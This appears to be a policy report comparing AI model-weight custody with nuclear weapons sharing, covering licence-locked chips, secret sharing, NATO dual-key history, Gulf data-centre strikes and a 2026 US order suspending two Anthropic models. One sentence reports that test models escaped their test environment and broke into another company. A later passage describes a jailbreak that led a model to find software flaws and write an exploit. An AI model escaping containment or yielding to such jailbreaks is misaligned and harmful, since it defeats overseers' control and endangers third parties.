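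### Chips that need a licence to run

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest locking AI chips instead of the weights. Each chip would need a new cryptographic signature at regular intervals, and would stop working if its licence ran out, if it detected tampering, or if someone moved it to a country where it was not allowed. They compare this to deactivating a stolen iPhone. The lock would use firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, and would build on security features that the H100 already has. They expect it to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but do not claim that it would be perfectly secure.

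Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worries that a skilled attacker could defeat a firmware lock at a single weak point. He proposes building thousands of small locks, called security blocks, into each chip's circuits. Each block would control a simple operation the chip cannot work without, such as part of its addition or the routing of data.

Each block has an allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. To get a licence, the block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops, and the chip stops producing correct results. An old licence cannot be reused because it matches an old random number.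 Because the block counts operations, it does not need a clock, which the host might tamper with.

The locks would take up little room. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The blocks store only the public half of a key pair, which can check licences but cannot create them, so taking a chip apart would not reveal a code. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie notes that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

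In some ways Petrie's design is closer to a PAL than encrypted weights are, because the lock is inside the machine and blocks something the machine needs to work until someone gives permission. But the design has not been built. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences as all needing more research.

Researchers also disagree about what should happen when permission runs out. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for slowing AI work gradually. It calls a complete shutdown too drastic because it would interrupt everything else running on the same system. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) allows either, and adds that chips could check their licences offline and receive new ones periodically, by courier if necessary. Petrie likewise proposes licences that last for days, so that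 a network failure would not immediately stop a data centre.

Nvidia's current tools can help locate a chip but do not lock it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes optional software that uses the chips' confidential-computing features and estimates their location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold.

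Congress is considering a similar requirement. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that several lawmakers want to attach this and related bills to the annual defence bill. The act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, and each chip would check its licence before connecting.

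Foreign governments may object to such locks. China's cybersecurity regulator has already asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. A licence that Washington could refuse to renew would give the United States more obvious power over a host's data centre.

### What the lock is attached to

A permissive action link (PAL) stays with its bomb, so a thief who takes the bomb across a border still needs the code to use it. Encryption protects stolen weights in the same way as long as the thief does not have the key. But once someone has a readable copy, they no longer need the key. Changing the key does not help, because the new key protects only the copies that the developer still has.

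A permissive action link (PAL) blocks the arming of a particular weapon, while encryption hides information. Once exposed in one place, that information can be used anywhere that has suitable machines.

A chip licence blocks a function of the chip, but it does not lock the weights. The nuclear equivalent would be a lock on the aircraft, which would not stop a thief from using a stolen bomb with another plane. If Abu Dhabi's chips needed American licences, a spy who copied a model there could still run it on unlicensed chips elsewhere. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, but a stolen copy of the trillion-weight model could run on 16 chips.

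Chips would be a good place for the lock if nearly all of them had one. Bellovin's rule for PALs was to find and block the one path that every use must take, and every use of a large model needs powerful chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* predicts that the share of unlicensed computing power will fall as new chips replace old ones, but acknowledges that a significant part of the world's supply would remain outside the system during the change. Some of the supply would remain outside permanently if any country made capable chips without the locks.

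The lock could also be attached to the weights. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that tie a model's weights to the security hardware of a single device. Research prototypes have scrambled a model's weights with a key derived from the unique properties of authorised hardware. Either method would make a copied file useless on other machines. But the authorised machine still has to turn the file into a working model, and someone who captured the weights at that point could use them elsewhere.

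A developer might also train a model to answer badly unless it receives a secret phrase. That lock would be part of the weights, as a PAL is part of a weapon, and would go wherever they went. But a thief could alter the weights. Gekker and colleagues cite research in which further training on relatively few examples removed a model's safeguards and left its abilities intact, and a secret-phrase lock might be just as easy to remove.

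Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a form of deterrence instead. A developer could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that it had planted hidden weaknesses in its weights, so that anyone who stole and used them might be exposing their own systems. This resembles the false markings on some early PALs. The announcement might make a cautious government hesitate, but it would not physically prevent anyone from running the model.

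### Locks as a reason to spread the weights

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, argue that better hardware checks could let the United States export AI chips and capabilities widely while protecting them from theft. Similarly, American generals came to accept PALs because locked weapons could be deployed in more places and closer to the front.

The argument depends on how good the lock is and how many new sites it is used to justify. With present hardware, a developer has good reason to trust confidential computing against administrators and ordinary criminals, but much less reason to trust it against a state that has physical access to the machines. Suppose, for illustration, that an unprotected site has a 2% chance of losing the weights each year and that the lock halves this. If the developer then felt safe enough to open three locked sites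 instead of the one unprotected site, its total annual risk would rise from 2% to about 3%.

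## Dual keys, consultation and the host's say

The host has no part in opening the coded locks on American bombs, but it bears much of the danger because an enemy who wanted to destroy the bombs would have to attack its territory. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the United States gave Britain, Italy and Turkey more control over some of the missiles they hosted. Neither the United States nor the host was supposed to be able to launch these missiles alone.

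### The Thors in Britain

In 1958 Britain agreed to take Thors, American ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from eastern England. It eventually had 60. Under the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), Britain provided the sites and would own the missiles as soon as its crews could operate them. The warheads stayed in "full United States ownership, custody and control", and launching the missiles was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments".

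The Americans had custody of the warheads, but if they had stored them all at Lakenheath, the missiles would have taken up to 57 hours to make ready. The two air forces instead settled on a two-key system, which cut the time to about 15 minutes. The Royal Air Force officer's key started the missile, and the American officer's key armed the warhead.

If the American officer refused, the British could at most fire a missile whose warhead would not explode, and the missile could not be launched without the British officer's key. The Americans were on a British base, and the arrangement worked only as long as both officers obeyed their governments and nobody took a key by force.

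The agreement required a joint decision only for launching the missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, British crews brought 59 of the 60 Thors to operational readiness. The published terms gave Washington no formal say in raising their readiness, although doing so could have alarmed Moscow.

Much of the wording was for the British public. In February 1958, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan asked Eisenhower for a clearer statement that British personnel would operate the missiles (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). He also wanted to change wording that he feared would lead people to think the missiles would be launched automatically if any ally was attacked. In his reply, Eisenhower accepted both changes and promised to try to keep American officials from mentioning that American crews might operate the first missiles (US State Department, *Telegram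 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1958).

The phrase "joint decision" predated the Thors. Britain had wanted a commitment that American bombers would not launch nuclear strikes from British bases without its consent. According to the National Security Archive, a communiqué of January 1952 made the emergency use of the bases a joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which left Washington room to act without British consent. The Thor agreement has a similar qualification, but Britain also held a key to the missiles.

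A key is little use unless the officer holding it knows whose order to obey. *A Nuclear Veto?*, Majnemer's analysis of allied control over American weapons, recounts that members of Parliament criticised the existing understandings as vague. The British government responded by negotiating the Murphy–Dean Agreement of June 1958. Matthew Jones's *A matter of joint decision* explains that the agreement set out how the British and American governments would consult before using American nuclear forces in Britain, or British forces armed with American warheads. Later prime ministers and presidents renewed it.

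### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

Most NATO countries on the continent refused to host American missiles, but Italy and Turkey accepted Jupiters, which were similar to Thors. According to Bernstein's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980), Turkey's agreement of October 1959 covered fifteen missiles. Turkey would own the missiles, the United States would own and hold the warheads, and soldiers from both countries would man the sites. A launch would need the approval of both governments and an order from NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general.

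Bernstein calls this "in principle, a dual-veto system" and doubts that it would have worked in a crisis. He asks whether the American troops could have stopped the Turkish government, or panicking Turkish soldiers, from seizing the warheads and launching. Kennedy evidently shared this worry, since he ordered in October 1962 that the missiles be destroyed if necessary to prevent an unauthorised launch. Turkey's veto was uncertain too. Americans manned the sites at first, so Turkey probably had to trust them to ask for its consent before launching. The Turkish air force took over the first three missiles only on 19 October 1962, during the crisis.

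In Italy, launching a Jupiter required physical keys from both Italian and American personnel. A separate 1962 agreement required both governments to consent to the use of any American nuclear weapon stored in Italy. But Majnemer notes that only the Jupiters had a second key to enforce this, so for the other weapons Italy had only the written agreement.

The Jupiters took hours to fire, and a sniper's bullet could disable one, so they were useful mainly for a first strike and likely to attract an attack. Members of Congress wanted to send a submarine with Polaris missiles to the area instead. Bernstein thinks Turkish officials would have found the submarine less attractive because the Jupiters were visible and, at least in principle, partly under Turkish control. A host may value partial control of a weapon even when the weapon makes it less safe.

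### American release and an allied pilot

None of today's hosts has a second key to the bombs. *Appendix II* of a study of cyber risks to NATO's nuclear weapons by Chatham House, a British research institute, calls the present system "dual key", but the coded locks it describes are under American control. American personnel open them, and the allied pilots then have full control of the bombs.

| Weapon | Who would deliver it | How the host could stop its use | How the United States could stop its use |
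| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thor in Britain | British crew | Withhold the launch key | Withhold the arming key |
| Jupiter in Italy | Italian and American personnel | Withhold its key | Withhold its key |
| Jupiter in Turkey | Turkish and American personnel | Refuse consent | Refuse consent and keep the warhead unarmed |
| B61 for an allied pilot | Host's air force | Order the pilot not to fly | Keep the bomb locked and in custody |
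| B61 for an American pilot | US Air Force | Close the base or its airspace | Give no order |

With a Thor, the American could refuse until shortly before launch, whereas American control of a B61 ends on the ground and the ally then has the bomb for the whole flight. The host can refuse to fly the mission, but it cannot stop the Americans from keeping the bomb from its pilots and either bringing in their own aircraft to deliver it or flying it out for use elsewhere.

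The host could then try to close its airspace or block the aircraft on the ground. Chatham House thinks a host's control of its bases would in effect let it prevent a strike "if it really wanted to", and considers unauthorised use by a host more worrying. Majnemer is less sure that a host would be willing or able to obstruct American forces. This may depend on the base, since the Dutch government could order its own pilots at Volkel not to fly, while the Italian government would have to obstruct an American fighter wing at Aviano.

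### What hosts receive instead of a key

From early in the Cold War, NATO governments repeatedly asked the United States to promise to consult them before using nuclear weapons, but the United States wanted to keep its freedom of action. The resulting Athens Guidelines of 1962 committed it to consult its allies "if time permitted". Kristensen and colleagues note that the allies themselves acknowledged that a nuclear crisis would leave extremely limited opportunities for consultation.

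The Nuclear Planning Group, which NATO created in December 1966, gave allies a regular place to discuss nuclear policy before any crisis. West Germany had a permanent seat from the start, along with the United States, Britain and Italy. Every NATO member except France now takes part. In 1968 the alliance also agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected by a proposed strike, including those providing the delivery vehicles or the territory. Majnemer stresses that this was not a formal veto. Nobody outside seems to know what "special weight" would mean if a host objected and others did not.

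Some hosts negotiated a greater say in private. Canada's agreement of 1963 required both governments to authorise the use of the American warheads there. Lester Pearson, soon to be prime minister, had told the public that "a Canadian finger would be on the safety catch". Canada's military objected that the warheads were for shooting down Soviet bombers already overhead, when there would be no time for a second government to decide. In 1965 the two governments listed emergencies in which the commander of North American air defence could act without Canadian approval, including a Soviet attack on North America, which the warheads were there to defend against.

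Joint exercises give the allies a more practical kind of influence. In the annual Steadfast Noon exercise, host pilots rehearse the nuclear mission and other countries practise supporting it with refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. An ally that takes part learns how the plans work and can object to a scenario while it can still be changed. The Americans also come to depend on the ally's help, though Majnemer thinks they could replace most of the support with their own forces.

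She describes the problem as a trade-off between credibility and consensus. An enemy is less likely to believe in a strike if many governments must approve it. Consultation could also be slow, and Chatham House reports one public estimate of 24 hours for the whole process, from request to release. But if the United States can act alone, a host may become a target because of a decision it opposed. The alliance has mostly avoided choosing between the two. In its 2022 factsheet, it promises approval by the Nuclear Planning Group, while the United States keeps the practical means to act without that approval.

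The hosts might well refuse. In a recent survey in Germany and the Netherlands, a majority opposed using nuclear weapons even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. Majnemer expects Poland and the Baltic states, which are closer to Russia, to care more about credibility. Consultation has survived partly because no crisis has forced the allies to find out what it means.

### Did sharing prevent a German bomb?

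Defenders of nuclear sharing often credit it with keeping allies, above all West Germany, from seeking their own bombs. West Germany faced Soviet forces across its border and had the industry to build a bomb. In 1954 it promised not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. But in 1957 and 1958 it discussed developing them jointly with France and Italy, until Charles de Gaulle ended the talks. Its interest was enough to worry its allies as well as Moscow.

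The most ambitious American answer was the Multilateral Force. The United States first proposed it in 1960, and by 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Each ship would have a crew from several NATO countries, so that no country could take the ship for itself. The allies would share the cost and the command, but the United States would keep a veto over firing. The US Navy tried a mixed crew on one of its destroyers.

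West Germany was the plan's strongest supporter. France refused to take part, Britain proposed a different force built around its own weapons, and the Soviet Union objected to any arrangement that brought Germans closer to control of nuclear weapons. For most allies, the plan meant paying for ships that could not fire without American consent. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964, and his negotiators gave it up during the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the terms used at the time, NATO had abandoned the "hardware" solution for "software", meaning consultation, planning and training.

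West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. This is consistent with the claim that taking part in NATO's nuclear planning and delivery made it easier for the country to forgo nuclear weapons of its own. Kristensen and colleagues describe how the treaty's drafters worded its first two articles to protect NATO's existing arrangements while denying West Germany control of nuclear weapons. Without the sharing arrangements, the West German government would have been harder to persuade to accept the treaty.

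But sharing was only one of several pressures on West Germany. The country depended on American troops, whom Washington could threaten to withdraw, and the Soviet Union might have gone to war over a German bomb programme. It is hard to say what West Germany would have done if it had had the troops and the treaty but not the shared bombs. For Belgium or the Netherlands, there is less reason to think sharing prevented anything.

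Hosting American nuclear weapons was not enough to reassure South Korea. The weapons were there from 1958 to 1991, yet the government began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it doubted that American troops would stay. American pressure stopped the programme. The case does not refute the argument for sharing, because South Korea had no NATO-style role in delivering the weapons it hosted.

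More credible American protection can even increase the demand for national weapons. Majnemer cites research by Lauren Sukin, who found that South Koreans with more faith in the American nuclear commitment could be more inclined to want their own bomb. Sukin argues that they feared the United States might use its weapons when they did not want it to. If she is right, sharing limits proliferation only when it offers the host some say over use as well as protection. Sharing probably helped in West Germany, as part of a bargain that also included troops, a treaty and a role in consultations.

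### Two shares of one key

Cryptography can reproduce the requirement that two governments act together. The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose a developer has encrypted a model's weights for a data centre abroad, and the key is the number 42. A real key would have up to 78 digits, but the method is the same.

The arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that numbers start again from 0 after 96, much as hours start again after 12. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a random number, here 17, and uses it as the slope of a line:

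f(x) = 42 + 17x

The key is the line's value at x = 0. The United States receives the value at x = 1, which is 59, and the host receives the value at x = 2, which is 76. Two points determine a line, so the governments can work back to the key together:

2 × 59 − 76 = 42

One share reveals nothing about the key. The host knows that the line has the value 76 at x = 2, but a line with any starting value can pass through that point. If the key were 10, a slope of 33 would give the host the same share, because 10 + 2 × 33 = 76. If the key were 90, a slope of 90 would too, because 90 + 2 × 90 = 270, which is 76 modulo 97. Since 97 is prime, each of the 97 possible keys gives this share with exactly one slope. The slope was random, so each key remains as likely as it was before the host saw its share.

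A faster computer would not help the host find the key, because the host's share contains no information about the key. This depends on the wrapping. In ordinary arithmetic with a positive slope, the host could tell from a share of 76 that the key was smaller than 76.

The scheme can include more parties. The value at x = 3 is 93, and any two of the three shares recover 42. If a third government held 93, it and the United States could unlock the weights over the host's objection. If the United States held both 59 and 93, it could unlock them alone, while the host could not. A host that wanted a veto would therefore have to know how many shares existed, who held them, and who had drawn the line, because that person already knows the key. Protected hardware could create the shares without showing anyone the key, but both governments would have to trust it.

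Secret sharing controls only the unlocking of the weights. The machine that combines the shares holds the full key and could keep it for later use unless its software reliably erases it. More elaborate methods let the parties decrypt the weights together without assembling the key in one place, but the result is still readable weights. Once the weights are readable, the model can answer a medical question or help with a cyberattack without either government acting again.

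Turning both keys on a Thor missile was almost the same event as using it, whereas a model might be unlocked once a day and used a million times. A host with one share of the key could refuse to unlock the model but would have no technical control afterwards, much like the American who releases a B61 to an allied pilot.

### What a host of weights would want

A nuclear host mainly fears that the United States will use the bombs against its wishes, while a host of AI weights would more often fear losing the use of the model. The host's hospitals, banks and ministries may have come to depend on the model, and in June 2026 an American order cut foreign users off from two models overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that the episode will strengthen the push in other countries for models of their own.

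A second key would not solve that problem. The host can already stop the service by cutting the power, as the British officer could stop a Thor launch. A share of the decryption key would give it another way to stop the model but would not help it keep the model running. To be assured of service, the host would need to be able to unlock the weights without the United States, which American custody is meant to prevent.

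The Thor agreement offers a model for a more realistic compromise. It had a minimum term of five years, after which either government could end it with six months' notice. A country hosting weights could ask for a similar minimum term and notice period, with exceptions for theft or a serious danger in the model. The developer could also promise to leave an older model running while the host found a replacement. These terms would not physically prevent an American cut-off, but they would give the host a clear breach to complain of and perhaps time to prepare.

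A host might also want a veto on some uses. If an American agency used a model in Abu Dhabi to plan cyberattacks on Iran, Iran might hold the Emirates responsible whether or not they had approved, as an enemy might blame a nuclear host for a strike from its territory. Secret sharing would suit this purpose poorly, because the host could block only the whole model, not particular uses. A better arrangement would require both governments to approve the software that runs the model and filters requests. The key service could then unlock the weights only for versions that both governments had signed.

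That arrangement would need an exception for urgent repairs, or a host could delay a security fix. The developer might be allowed to tighten the filters immediately but need the host's signature to loosen them. The filters would also make mistakes, so a veto over categories of use is weaker than a veto over a missile launch, though it is closer to what the host wants.

Third, a host might seek a seat in decisions about which models come to the site, what tests they must pass and what the developer must report after an accident, perhaps through a body modelled on the Nuclear Planning Group. A promise to consult only "if time permits" would be harder to justify than it is for nuclear weapons, because moving a new model into a data centre takes weeks of preparation. Urgent action against a break-in would still have to come before consultation.

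European hosts already have something of this kind through ordinary law. RUSI explains that the EU's AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI contrasts this with an American executive order of June 2026, which offers the US government a voluntary preview of certain models under a classified threshold. A Dutch official on the Nuclear Planning Group has no power over a B61 comparable to the AI Office's published power to test models.

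### Building a separate model

In August 2026, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argued in *Access is Not Safety*, written for Uppsala University, that a say in American decisions would not be enough. They start from the position of countries like Sweden that cannot build frontier models alone. Such a country can adopt foreign models and depend on the states that control them, or limit its use of them and fall behind. The researchers propose that mid-sized economies instead pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data in a partnership and train their own models.

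Their first reason is that Europe depends on a private company for its best cyber capability, and a foreign government can revoke that access. Their second is safety, because members of a partnership would have influence over how their own model is trained and tested, which access to a finished model doesn't give them. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into another company, and Anthropic found that its models had done something similar in three cases.

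The safety argument is the weaker of the two. A European partnership could train its own model carefully, but the American models would still exist, and their failures could still reach European computers. As a latecomer, the partnership would also feel pressure to catch up, which the paper identifies as one source of risk in the private laboratories. The paper accepts that a partnership would not put safety first by default, but its members would have the chance to choose a different strategy.

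Their argument about dependence is more convincing, provided the partnership can build a competitive model. Europe has about a tenth as much operational AI computing power as the United States, and the authors expect a substantial gap to last through 2030. They rely on distributed training, in which data centres in several countries work on one model, but acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newest techniques at the scale of the largest models. The partnership would still have to buy its chips.

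Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes something between this and dependence on American companies. The United States would lead a joint project with its allies and the developers, and train frontier models at heavily guarded sites. He argues that such a project could be more legitimate and secure than one run by a single state or by large technology companies, and access to advanced chips would give allies a reason to join.

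The two proposals depend partly on opposite assumptions about technology. Belfield expects frontier training to remain enormously expensive and concentrated, and says his plans would be much less compelling if distributed training advanced far enough. The Uppsala plan depends on that advance happening. Politically, Belfield's project is closer to the Multilateral Force, and allies would again ask what they were paying for if Washington kept the final say. The Uppsala partnership is closer to the joint bomb that France, Italy and West Germany discussed in 1957, since it is meant to operate without American permission.

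### The case for sole American control

Washington has good reasons to resist sharing control, the strongest being the risk of theft. Each government that could unlock the weights would add officials, machines and procedures for a spy to attack. Requiring two key shares protects against a thief who gets only one, but it does not protect the readable weights once a site is running. If partners also insisted on their own copies, the weights would be only as secure as they were with the least secure partner.

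Speed is another reason, because a developer that discovers a model can help people build weapons, or that someone has broken into a site, should be able to shut the model down within minutes. Adding a second government to that decision could cause a delay as damaging as the one Canada's generals feared. A single owner also makes it clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Consultation among many governments might only blur that responsibility, especially if they abandon the promise of consensus in an emergency, as NATO members might.

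The nuclear record also offers support. The American veto was the only feature to survive every change in NATO's arrangements, and no ally has ever used an American bomb without permission. The veto helped reassure the Soviet Union during the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An American developer could similarly tell a worried rival that hosts could not use its models for their own purposes.

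These reasons support American control over who can read the weights and over an emergency shutdown. They are less convincing as grounds for letting Washington alone decide when to withdraw a service that is working safely. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe the reason given for the June order as overstated, and the United States lifted the order on 1 July. A host with a right to notice and an explanation might have exposed the mistake sooner, without needing a key to the weights.

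## Taking weapons or weights back in a crisis

Governments negotiate custody arrangements while on good terms, but the arrangements matter most when a host goes to war, loses control of its own army or falls out with the United States. Turkey has done all three since 1962 while hosting American weapons, and there is no public record of the United States flying them out in an emergency. Similar questions arose for AI in 2026, when Iran struck data centres in the Gulf and an American order led a developer to switch off two models worldwide.

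### The Jupiters in October 1962

On 22 October 1962, a few hours before he told the public about the Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy discussed the Jupiter missiles in Turkey with his advisers. He feared that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union would attack the Jupiters in reply, and that their crews would then fire them without asking him. The Joint Chiefs resisted sending a special order forbidding this because they thought it would undercut their standing orders, but Kennedy wanted it sent anyway.

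Under the order, the American custodians in Italy and Turkey were to destroy or disable the Jupiters rather than let anyone fire them without the president's permission, even if a site came under attack. The order is well documented, but nobody had to carry it out, and it is uncertain whether the custodians could have. They would have had to recognise an unauthorised launch in time and then wreck a weapon in front of the crew trying to fire it.

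On 27 October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey within several months. The Turkish government did not know of this promise, but agreed early in 1963 to give up the missiles. American submarines with Polaris missiles began patrolling the Mediterranean in their place. Even with Turkey's consent, the withdrawal took about six months, and the last Jupiters left in April.

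### The war over Cyprus in 1974

In July 1974, officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus, and Turkey invaded the island five days later. The United States had nuclear weapons in both Greece and Turkey and feared that one of the two countries might seize some. The US secretary of defense reportedly learned that some local commanders wanted the weapons, and troops tried to enter one air base.

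The Americans reportedly took their bombs off both countries' alert aircraft and moved the warheads of Greek air defence missiles from the field into storage. This was a sensible first step because stored weapons are harder to use than loaded ones, and the move required no transport aircraft or new agreement. Most of the details come from officials' later recollections, so it is hard to judge how close the troops came to the bombs.

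Greece left NATO's military command that August because the alliance had not stopped Turkey. American bombs nevertheless stayed in Greece until 2001.

### Incirlik in 2016 and 2019

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled fighter jets flown by the plotters. The government responded by cutting the base's outside electricity and closing the airspace to military flights. American flights resumed after about a day, but the base ran on generators for about a week. The authorities also arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, as a suspected plotter.

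Outside analysts estimated at the time that about 50 American bombs were at Incirlik. Commentators feared that mutineers, a crowd or the government itself might try to take them. The power cut, the airspace closure and the arrest are well documented, but no public evidence shows that anyone approached the vaults or that the Americans moved a bomb. Still, the officer in charge of the Turkish side of the base was a suspect, and an evacuation flight would have needed airspace that Turkey had just closed.

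In October 2019 Turkey sent troops into northern Syria against Kurdish forces that had fought alongside the Americans. David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that State and Energy Department officials were reviewing plans to evacuate the bombs from Turkey. Kristensen and colleagues, citing his article, describe it as a Pentagon review. Sanger wrote that removing the bombs could in effect end the alliance with Turkey, while leaving them there would prolong the risk. President Trump said publicly that he was confident the weapons were safe.

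The nuclear mission apparently continued. Kristensen and colleagues cite a July 2023 visit during which Air Force leaders discussed Incirlik's "surety mission", a term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control. The usual estimate for the base has fallen since 2019 to 20 to 30 bombs, so the United States may have quietly removed some, but no public document links the change to the Syrian crisis.

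### Ways to take back a bomb

The emergency plans are secret. The times in this table are rough inferences from the equipment and the bases.

| Option | Likely time | What it requires | Host's consent | What stays in the host country |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move the bomb from an aircraft to a vault | Under an hour | The American unit on the base | Not needed if the host does not resist | The whole bomb |
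| Fly it out | Days | A transport aircraft, a trained crew and a guarded route to the runway | Needed in practice | Nothing |
| Disable it | Minutes | Access to the bomb and, for some methods, a code | Not needed | A broken bomb and its nuclear material |
| Destroy it with explosives | Minutes to hours | Charges and people trained to place them | Not needed | Wreckage and scattered plutonium |

Flying the bombs out is the only option that leaves the host with nothing. Kristensen and colleagues say the C-17A is the only transport aircraft authorised to move them. Thirty B61-12s weigh roughly 11 tonnes, about a seventh of what one C-17A can lift, so weight is not a constraint. The certified crews belong to a wing in Washington state, about half a day's flight from Turkey. The squadron would then have to raise each bomb from its vault and take it past the host's guards to the aircraft. The aircraft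 would also need permission to land and leave.

Satellite images show new parking areas for C-17A transport aircraft at Kleine Brogel, Volkel, Büchel and Ghedi, which should make it quicker to bring bombs in or take them out. Kristensen and colleagues mention no such work at Incirlik, although large American transports already use that base. An evacuation is therefore easiest to prepare in the countries where the United States is least likely to need one.

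Disabling a bomb through its coded lock, which the newer locks allow, is quicker than flying it out and does not depend on the host's airspace. But the host could keep the uranium and plutonium and study the design. Blowing the bomb up with explosives would damage more of the design but do far more harm to the surroundings. In 1966 an American bomber broke up over the Spanish village of Palomares, and the conventional explosives in two of its hydrogen bombs went off when they hit the ground. There was no nuclear explosion, but the United States had to ship about 1,400 tonnes of contaminated soil and vegetation home. Similar contamination at Incirlik could affect many more people, because the base is on the edge of Adana, a city of well over a million.

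During the generals' revolt in Algeria in April 1961, France detonated a nuclear device at its test site in the Sahara. Some accounts say the government wanted to keep the device out of the generals' hands. But France had already planned the test, and historians disagree about how much the revolt sped it up.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Iran was attacking Gulf states that host American forces, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. In September, Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region.

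In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The Emirates had planned a single campus of 26 square kilometres. Reuters reported on 11 September that they would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities, such as those for military data, inside mountains. The first phase, Stargate UAE, was expected to go ahead with some added protection. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how close the government was to a final plan. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that the details were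 under continuous review.

Spreading out the buildings would limit what one missile could destroy, as it did for the bombs in Europe. But a developer that ran the same model at five sites would need five enclaves, each with its own vetted staff and spare parts.

After an attack, the developer has to protect the copies of the weights in the damaged building. Firefighters, salvage crews and soldiers may have to enter the enclave, and the American staff may already have left. The staff should therefore be able to shut down every machine that holds readable weights before they leave, even if the building still has power, so that only encrypted copies remain. It is not publicly known whether the machines damaged in March held the weights of any closed model.

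### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong protections against misuse for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic offered it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, its programme for helping organisations find and fix flaws in important software.

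On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two models. The rule applied everywhere, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

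Anthropic received the US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison had a script sending the model a greeting about once a minute, and he recorded in a piece with the same title (2026) that the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. The shutdown, including Anthropic's decision about how to comply, had taken 4 hours and 38 minutes. A company can withdraw a model this way because its customers use it over a network and do not receive copies, as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) points out.

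The government cited two legal powers, one covering emerging technologies that are essential to national security and the other covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards.

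Accounts differ about which jailbreak led to the order. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* links the order to a method published on the social network X two days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead describes a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's version is more likely, since Mayer Brown also cites press reports that an American company had warned senior officials.

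Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the order disproportionate. It said it had tested eight other models, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same exploit. The company was citing its own tests in its own defence, and outsiders have little to compare them with, because the government did not publish the order and, by Anthropic's account, at first offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

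The legal basis was also new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that a customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's powers.

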